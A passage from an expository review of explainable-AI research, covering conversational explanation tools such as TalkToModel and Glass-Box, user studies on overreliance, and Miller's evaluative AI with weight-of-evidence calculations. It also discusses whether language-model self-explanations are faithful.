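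| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Fan and colleagues think explanations mislead people most in subjects that depend on facts, where they can sound authoritative. But history depends on facts at least as much as business does. The participants may just have known more history than medicine, or the medical questions may have been harder.

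Palod and colleagues found that people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged answers more accurately when they saw the model's full reasoning, while people who said they knew the answer at once judged less accurately. In the first group, 47% of judgements were correct with the answer alone and 59% with the reasoning. In the second group, the figures were 80% and 64%. These are small subgroups of already small groups, but they show why it matters to include people who get no explanation, since people who can't check an answer are easily misled even without one.

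The evidence on other characteristics comes mostly from Fan and colleagues. People with a bachelor's or master's degree trusted wrong answers almost 0.6 points less than right ones, compared with about 0.2 points for people with less education. The gap was 0.14 points for people aged 18 to 24 and more than a point for the few participants over 65. People who already trusted AI strongly gave wrong answers relatively high trust (4.61), and Fan and colleagues count them among the most vulnerable. But they trusted right answers even more (5.78), so they told the two apart better than most.

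Prior belief also seems to matter, but its effect is harder to measure. Palta and colleagues found that answers rated higher without an argument rose less, or fell more, once people saw one. They take this as a sign that first impressions anchor later ones. However, they calculated the change by subtracting the original rating, so if that rating was too high by chance, the later one would probably be lower even if the argument influenced no one. The Eurovision participants are better evidence that people hold on to their first judgement, because they had made one themselves and rarely gave it up.

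All these defences work against wrong answers but are much weaker against unacceptable reasons, because checking an answer doesn't reveal how the model reached it. The law students all had at least some familiarity with bail decisions and knew exactly which facts they didn't want a model to use. That knowledge helped them reject the model when an explanation showed race and gender, but they couldn't use it to detect that an explanation had left race and gender out.

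## Can follow-up questions recover what an explanation left out?

One of those law students might have discovered the model's use of race by asking whether it would have made the same prediction about a white defendant, but the students had only a printed list of rules. Some researchers therefore want explanations to be conversations, in which the first answer is short, as people prefer, and users can ask for more. Selection then determines what users hear first without limiting what they can find out. Conversation helps people answer questions that researchers give them, but there is less evidence that it improves their decisions, and users still have to think of what to ask.

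### From one answer to a conversation

Miller illustrated the idea with an imaginary dialogue about his arthropod program. The program first cites the eight legs to explain why it chose "spider" over "beetle". When the user asks how it got that number, it highlights the legs it counted. It then explains that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were spiders. When the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, the program answers that it classifies only arthropods.

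The short answers together cover the picture, the training data and the program's purpose. But each question follows from the previous answer, and the user never asks about wings. If the program had actually decided by counting wings, the conversation could have gone the same way, and the user would only have learned more about legs.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposed building systems that give an initial explanation and then take follow-up questions. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), 24 of 26 practitioners disliked being unable to ask follow-up questions about explanations.

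Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe a working system called Glass-Box, which answers spoken or typed questions about a credit model. The model is a decision tree, and Glass-Box takes its explanations from the tree itself, so they are true of the model. Users can ask four main kinds of question:

- "Why?" gives the shortest counterfactual explanation.
- "Why despite?" gives a counterfactual that doesn't change the features the user names.
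- "Why given?" gives a counterfactual that does change them.
- "What if?" gives the model's decision about a case the user makes up.

In Sokol and Flach's system, someone who keeps asking "Why?" eventually gets every counterfactual, starting with those that change the fewest features. Sokol and Flach collected only informal feedback, from 17 people. Many were satisfied with the answers, but some worried that they couldn't convince the system that a decision was wrong.

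### How TalkToModel answers a question

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, extended this approach to any model that classifies data in tables. Suppose a doctor asks what a diabetes model would predict for patients over 30 if their body mass index rose by 10. A language model translates the question into three operations in a small programming language: select the patients over 30, add 10 to their body mass index, and predict. The software runs these operations on the diabetes model. In the paper's example, the share of patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The software inserts these figures into a prewritten sentence, so the language model doesn't write the answer and can't invent a reason.

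Running the model on changed data gives an exact answer, but asking which features matter most requires a method such as LIME or SHAP, and these can disagree. TalkToModel tries several versions and picks the one with the highest score:

score = sum over *k* = 1 to *K* of the average |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with random changes to the top *k* features)|

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the input, and *K* is half the number of features. An explanation scores well if changing the features it ranks highest has a large effect on the output. Users then don't have to make a choice they may not understand, but the score is another proxy for faithfulness.

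The translation can also be wrong. The recommended language model translated 64–77% of test questions exactly, depending on the dataset, but only 24–51% of those that needed a combination of operations that was not in its training examples. When a translation is wrong, the user can get a correct answer to a different question. The replies include the group and the change they cover, so users have a chance to notice the error.

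Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel as a whole by asking 45 health workers and 13 machine-learning professionals ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model. Each participant answered five with TalkToModel and five with a popular dashboard, and could mark any question "could not determine".

| Participants | Measure | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
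| Health workers | Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals | Questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals | Correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

The health workers answered about 49% of questions correctly with the dashboard and 79% with TalkToModel, counting unanswered questions as wrong. Across the study, the median time per question was 159 seconds with the dashboard and 76 with TalkToModel. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions that required several steps to look up, so a better dashboard might have narrowed the gap.

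A more serious limitation is that the researchers wrote the questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. The study shows that people can get answers from TalkToModel, but not that they would have thought of the questions themselves. *SimXAI* (2026), a newer study of conversational explanation, also gave participants questions from a prepared pool.

### The loan refusal as a conversation

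Suppose the lender's first answer is "You recently missed a payment", and the applicant can then question a system like TalkToModel. She might ask:

| Question | Change to her application | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Would I have been approved without the missed payment? | Remove the missed payment | −3, refused |
| What if I had only reduced my debt? | Set debt to the average | −1, refused |
| What if I had done both? | Make both changes | +2, approved |
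| What if I lived somewhere else? | Set postcode to the average | +2, approved |

The first question is useful because it shows her that paying on time wouldn't have been enough. After the third, she knows how she could have got the loan, and both changes are things she would expect a lender to care about. She therefore has little reason to ask the last question, which would reveal her largest loss. If she stops after the third, she will have reconstructed the lender's misleading story from three true answers, and she may believe it more firmly because she checked it herself.

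The scores could make her suspicious. An average applicant scores 9, but she would score only 2 even with average debt and no missed payment, so something else must be lowering her score. If the system told her only "approved" or "refused", she wouldn't have that clue. She could also find the postcode by asking what counted most against her, but only if she suspected that the first answer had left it out.

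### Do conversations improve understanding or only confidence?

The best evidence that conversation improves understanding comes from Zhang, Yang and Li's *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023). They showed 120 people pictures that three image classifiers had labelled identically. LIME or Grad-CAM, another attribution method, highlighted different parts of the picture for each classifier. Participants used the highlights to judge which classifier would be most accurate on new pictures. Half of them then discussed the highlights in an online chat, while the others reread the explanations for 15 minutes, and everyone took the test again.

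| Method and activity | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, chat | 38% | 53% |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM, chat | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% |

People who chatted also rated their own understanding about 1.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, so their confidence rose along with their performance. But a human expert wrote the replies, which participants thought came from an AI system. Many of their questions were about the basics of machine learning, so the experiment mainly shows the value of a good tutor. Zhang and colleagues also chose pictures for which the better classifier had the more sensible highlights. Picking the classifier with sensible-looking highlights therefore worked well here, but it would mislead people if the highlights were plausible and unfaithful.

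He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, got less encouraging results with automated answers. They asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, using a dashboard, a chat with preset questions, or an assistant built on GPT-4 that accepted any question. (Another group used a variant of the preset chat, with similar results.)

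| Help available | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Preset chat | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 11% | 48% | 63% |

People who saw explanations followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The GPT-4 group switched away from correct answers significantly more often than the dashboard group. The GPT-4 group also spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for people who saw only the advice, but final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

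He and colleagues claim in their abstract that conversation improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but their test found no support for this. The GPT-4 group scored worst on the objective measure of understanding. That measure compares the three factors people considered most important for their own decision with SHAP's ranking, so someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would also score badly. The evidence of overreliance is therefore stronger than the evidence of poorer understanding. The researchers suspect that fluent conversation strengthens the illusion of explanatory depth.

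A small study found almost no difference between letting people ask their own questions and giving them a fixed list of questions and answers. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people a model that predicted bike rentals badly because the researchers had trained it on too little data. Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the predictions. Some could also question a language model that had access to the prediction model, while the others had the fixed list. In a later test without this help, the chat group answered 50% of questions about the prediction model correctly and the other group 47%. The chat group identified 34% of the model's weak spots and the other group 31%.

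Neither difference was significant, and participants made only modest use of the help. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change much, but with so few people, the true difference in understanding could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points in favour of the fixed list to 15 points in favour of the chat. The results are preliminary, and the study had no group without either kind of help.

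### Computed answers and generated answers

All these automated systems explain a separate predictive model. If the loan applicant asks TalkToModel about her missed payment, the software changes her application and reruns the lender's model. But if a language model made the decision and she asks it the same question, it will normally just generate more text, which isn't guaranteed to match what the model would have done.

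If someone had asked GPT-5.2 whether gender mattered to its choice in the traffic dilemma, it could have repeated the principles it had already given. The researchers found the contradiction only by swapping the genders and running the model again. Further questions may not reveal such contradictions, because a model's input includes its earlier answers and it can produce new ones that match them.

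Generated answers have some value, since language models' explanations help an observer predict what the models will do. But *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) warns that explanations aren't faithful when a language model explains a machine-learning model directly, without a method such as feature attribution. Developers could do better by having software answer "what if" questions about a language model the way TalkToModel does. To find out whether the branch manager's remark changed a loan decision, the software would delete the remark and run the model again, several times if its answers varied.

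The GPT-4 assistant in He and colleagues' study ran established explanation methods and then described the results in its own words. Even if its descriptions were accurate, people still relied on it too much, so computing the answers solves only part of the problem.

### Questions nobody asks

Many people ask few questions. *Show Me How* (2025) found that novices who used a health chatbot rarely asked detailed follow-up questions and often just thanked it or agreed. Only about 29% of them used the visual explanations to check its recommendations, compared with 65% of better-informed users. In a pilot study described in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), lay users struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range. The loan applicant may not even feel uncertain. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) notes that people who know they are uncertain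 may still not know which explanation would help.

People can also stay misled by a first explanation after seeing a better one. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Seven assumed that the features in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important ones, which a counterfactual can't show. The researchers then showed them several explanations together and let them question a chatbot that ran the appropriate method for each question. Neither approach reliably corrected their mistakes. One person still thought the features in the counterfactual were the important ones after reading an explanation that listed each feature's importance.

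Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells users why the current explanation can't answer their question, then gives one that can. In a study with 316 people, it significantly improved their ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation didn't support. But the chatbot responds only to questions. It could correct the loan applicant if she asked which factor mattered most, but she might never learn about her postcode if she asked only how to reapply.

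One remedy is to suggest questions, as *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* recommends. A permanent button labelled "What counted most against me?" would lead the applicant to her postcode even if she had never thought of it. Glass-Box answers a similar question, "Is the decision fair?", by looking for a counterfactual that changes a protected feature such as age or gender. But its designers have to mark those features in advance, so it would miss the postcode unless somebody had recognised that postcodes can stand in for a protected feature.

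The lender could also volunteer the largest factor missing from its first answer: "You recently missed a payment, but your postcode counted against you more." That addition is enough to pass the elimination test. The applicant could then start with the factor she was least likely to ask about.

One extra factor won't always be enough. If the applicant had lost the same 16 points through 16 factors worth one point each, the lender would have to name 11 of them before removing the other five would no longer get her the loan. The largest omitted factor also depends on whom she is compared with. Compared with her neighbour, who has the same postcode, it would be her debt, and volunteering that would only complete the lender's misleading explanation. A rule about volunteering factors would therefore have to specify the comparison as well.

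Sokol and Flach warn that each answer reveals part of the model, so someone who asks enough questions could copy it or learn to game it. They suggest limiting the number of questions from people the lender doesn't trust, or making the figures in the answers less precise. Either measure would make it harder for an honest applicant to discover by trial and error that her postcode affected the decision, so a lender that adopts one has more reason to tell her without being asked.

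## Does showing evidence for and against several answers avoid the problem?

A lender that answers follow-up questions, or volunteers a factor it left out, is still explaining a decision its model has already made. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that for important decisions, an AI system should usually show people the evidence for and against each option they consider and let them decide, without giving an answer of its own. Miller, who is also the leading advocate of human-like explanation, calls this *evaluative AI*, or hypothesis-driven decision support. This approach makes one-sided explanations harder to give, but experiments have had mixed results on whether it improves decisions, and the evidence can still be incomplete or unfaithful.

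### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then argues for it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. During a talk, Miller asked more than 100 people which friend they would rather have, and only three chose Bluster. This may be weak evidence of what people want when they have work to do. Miller also describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think before relying on an AI system slightly reduced overreliance, but participants liked those designs least.

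Miller thinks most explainable AI resembles Bluster, including the contrastive explanations he had recommended in his earlier survey. An answer to "Why A rather than B?" gives reasons for A and against B, but no reasons why B might be right.

His example of the alternative is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It covers seven diagnoses and highlights the three most likely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, and that its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at the evidence for another diagnosis.

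Normally, the system chooses both the answer and the few causes it cites. In evaluative AI, the person picks the answer to examine, and the display must include the evidence against it. But Miller writes that explanations should still be selected, and he suggests giving people the most important information first.

Miller bases the design of evaluative AI on research into how experts decide. In a study by Rudolph, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. Trainees who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. He thinks evaluative AI suits decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable for the result and has time to explore the options.

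### How to weigh a piece of evidence

To show evidence for and against a hypothesis, a system needs to calculate which way each finding points and how strongly. One way is the *weight of evidence*, a measure popularised by the statistician I. J. Good. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, it is:

weight of evidence = log [P(*e* given *h*) / P(*e* given not *h*)]

The weight is positive if the evidence is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and negative if it is less probable. Suppose a doctor is considering melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and the lesion has an irregular border but a uniform colour. These made-up figures assume that the two findings are independent of each other, both in people with melanoma and in people without it:

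| Finding | Probability if melanoma | Probability if not | Ratio | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | +1.10 |
| Uniform colour | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Both together | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.5 | +0.41 |

Together, the findings favour melanoma only slightly. An explanation that gave one reason would have cited the border and omitted the colour, which cancels more than half of the border's weight. That omission could matter to a doctor. If 20% of similar patients have melanoma, the border alone would raise the probability to 43%, but the two findings together would raise it only to 27%.

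The weights can be added because they are logarithms. If the findings aren't independent, the second weight has to take the first finding into account. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) describes Good's proof that, apart from the choice of scale, this is the only measure that meets three conditions: it depends only on the two probabilities in the formula, it determines the new probability of the hypothesis when combined with the old one, and it can be added across pieces of evidence.

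### Do people make better decisions?

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with 302 members of the public. Participants saw six facts about a house, such as its age, location and quality of construction, and divided 100 points among a low, medium and high price according to how likely they thought each was. One group saw an AI model's prediction and the weights of evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same weights without the prediction. The third group saw the weights for all three prices, also without the prediction.

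Each participant judged 12 houses, and the researchers chose them so that the model was wrong about six. They scored decisions with a version of the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (confidence in the chosen answer − result)²

The result is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and people score worst when they are confident and wrong.

| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all three prices |
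|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time taken | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence for all three prices had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups. They agreed with the model's mistakes much less often than people who saw its prediction, and they took no longer. But the gain in decision quality was small, and all three groups scored worse than 0.25, the Brier score for reporting 50% confidence in every answer. The task was unusually hard because the model was wrong so often.

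That error rate also favoured evaluative AI. Compared with people who saw the prediction, the third group agreed with 20.6 percentage points fewer of the model's wrong answers but missed 6.6 points more of its right ones. When half the answers are wrong, the benefit of the first difference outweighs the harm of the second. But if people behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, showing the prediction would produce more correct answers, even assuming that everyone who avoided a wrong prediction found the right price.

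The group that saw only one set of weights is a weak comparison because its participants weren't told which price the evidence referred to. In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 new participants to explain each choice in writing. People with one unlabelled set of weights often ignored them and relied on the facts about the house. People with evidence for all three prices used it more than the other groups did, and some noticed when the model's evidence didn't clearly favour one price. One wrote that the evidence for low and medium prices was "the same".

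*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports less encouraging results from 375 people in Germany. Participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and health. More accurate estimates, measured by Brier score, earned them a bonus of up to £6. Some participants had no help, and the others had different kinds of help from a simple model that was right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool. In the evaluative AI group, participants could press one button to see evidence for a high income and another to see evidence against it.

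| Help available | Brier score | Seconds per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. All the groups given evidence were slower than those given no help or only a recommendation. The study may have been too small to detect a benefit as modest as the one Le and colleagues found, although the averages show no sign of one.

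The design may explain some of the disagreement. There were only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and there were no other hypotheses to explore. The people in Kornowicz's study also judged only four cases and had no special expertise. Neither experiment tested the accountable experts Miller had in mind.

Medicine is a more natural setting. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a web tool that lets people explore positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-term clinical case study, describes evaluative AI as better suited to experts in fields such as medicine and law, but warns that these experts may prefer the ease of a recommendation. These works make a case for using evaluative AI in medicine but don't show that it improves diagnoses. The dermatology experiments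 by Zhang, Wang and colleagues included 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, a useful mix for testing this, but they studied explanations of an AI model's own diagnosis rather than evaluative AI.

### Will people do the extra work?

Miller expects evaluative AI to require more effort from its users. He also sees a real risk that people will ignore the evidence, just as they often ignore explanations. He replies that people may engage more when they control which options to examine and the system follows how they naturally think.

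In Kornowicz's study, 57 of the 91 people with buttons (63%) opened the evidence for every person they judged. The rest skipped at least some of it, even with money at stake. But the group with buttons didn't report a significantly higher mental workload than any other group, so people may have skipped evidence because it didn't seem worth opening, rather than because it was exhausting to use.

People without help were also more likely to mention specific characteristics when they described how they had decided (92%, compared with 55% of the evaluative AI group). Kornowicz suggests that people with AI support left some of the thinking to the system. But someone who relied on the evidence might have written "I looked at the pros and cons", so the difference doesn't prove that the evaluative AI group thought less.

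Showing both sides therefore doesn't guarantee that people will read both. Displaying the main evidence for and against an option side by side would at least prevent them from opening only one list, but would also take away some of the control Miller wants them to have.

### Who chooses the hypotheses?

The list of possible answers is itself a selection. If the right diagnosis isn't among the options, the doctor may find good evidence for the best of the wrong ones. Miller's prototype makes this more likely by drawing attention to three of seven diagnoses, although a long list would make the tool harder to use. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing a set of likely answers, lets developers control how often, on average, the set leaves out the right answer. Kornowicz describes a study by Cresswell and colleagues (2024) in which this method improved people's accuracy at classifying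 images.

The choice of hypotheses also changes the weights, much as the choice of foil changes a contrastive explanation. "Not melanoma" means all the other diagnoses under consideration. Suppose there are two equally common ones, and irregular borders occur in 10% of cases of the first and 30% of cases of the second. The average is 20%, so an irregular border has a weight of +1.10, as before. If the system drops the first diagnosis and recalculates using 30%, the weight falls to +0.69, even though the lesion and the melanoma figures haven't changed.

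Somebody also has to choose which findings can count as evidence. Le and colleagues reduced 28 facts about each house to six. *Domain 2*, which contains materials for a study of skin cancer diagnosis, lists seven visual features, including irregular pigmentation and a whitish veil. If a classifier relied on something outside such a list, the doctor could examine the evidence for every diagnosis without seeing it.

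When the list does include the important factors, such a display can prevent the omission in the loan example. A loan officer would see that the applicant's postcode counted against her more than anything else. The officer might decide that where she lives shouldn't count, and approve her. Le and colleagues suggest that doctors could do much the same. If a model gives weight to dense hair in a picture of a lesion, the doctor can set that weight to zero.

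Showing evidence for and against several answers helps the officer more than the applicant. If she is refused and asks why, she needs an explanation of the officer's decision. The officer may say it was because she missed a payment, and may even believe this, but could be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment suggests that even people who are shown all the evidence may not accurately report how they used it.

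### Is the evidence faithful?

Evidence can be faithful to a model and still point to the wrong answer. For one house in the experiment by Le and colleagues, all the evidence supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the price was high. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence", but the model was wrong about the house, and the display may have described the model accurately.

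Double counting can cause the same problem. Suppose that every lesion with an irregular border is also asymmetric, and vice versa. Asymmetry then adds no information, but a model that treats the two features as independent will give each a weight of +1.10. Together, the two weights will multiply the odds of melanoma by nine instead of three. A display of both weights is faithful to the model but will mislead the doctor about the patient.

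The evidence can also be unfaithful. Le and colleagues took their evidence directly from the model, a naive Bayes classifier, which combines the same kind of probabilities that appear in the weights. Even so, adding up the weights can be inaccurate when there are more than two answers. Suppose diagnoses A, B and C are equally likely, and two findings occur independently among patients with the same diagnosis. Each finding occurs in 50% of patients with A, 90% with B and 10% with C. Each finding is as common in A as in the other two diagnoses on average, so its weight for A is 0. But both findings occur together in 25% of patients with A and 41% of the others, so their combined weight is −0.49. Someone who added the separate weights would get 0 and miss that the findings together count against A.

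With a neural network, developers would often have to get the evidence from a separate method, which would have all the problems of post-hoc explanation. Kornowicz used SHAP to sort characteristics into evidence for and against, then had GPT-4o turn the numbers into text. That worked as evidence about a simple model, but with a more complicated one, an error in either step could make the display inaccurate even though it looked balanced.

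### Treating explanations as arguments

Language models can produce something that looks like evaluative AI without calculated weights, because they can argue for any answer on request. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using this ability by having decision-makers treat a self-explanation as an argument to be judged, not as a report of how the model reached its answer. In medicine, a language model could present the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Developers could restrict the model to giving arguments instead of final decisions, or use several models to argue for different views.

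Herrewijnen and colleagues don't test the idea in this opinion paper. They suggest comparing people who get such arguments with people who get none or only a basic explanation, and measuring their accuracy, workload and harmful mistakes. For groups, they suggest checking whether a wider range of arguments keeps people from agreeing too soon.

Those tests are important because written arguments don't come with weights. A strong case and a weak one can each fill a paragraph, so a diagnosis with little support may look almost as likely as the right one. Palta and colleagues found that one-sided arguments can sway people. A language model can also invent facts for either side.

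Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating explanations as arguments, but they still think an explanation should be faithful as well as useful. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". This seems to conflict with their proposal, because people usually judge an argument by whether its premises are true and support its conclusion, not by whether they caused the speaker to believe it. If a language model's explanation cites a lesion's irregular border, a doctor can look at the border and decide what it means, whether or not the border influenced the model.

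The condition makes more sense when the action depends on how the model works. A doctor deciding whether to trust the model with the next patient, or an engineer looking for a fault, needs to know what the model relied on. A loan officer can check the argument that an applicant recently missed a payment and take it into account. But unless the argument is also a faithful explanation, the officer can't use it to assure the applicant that the model didn't use her postcode.
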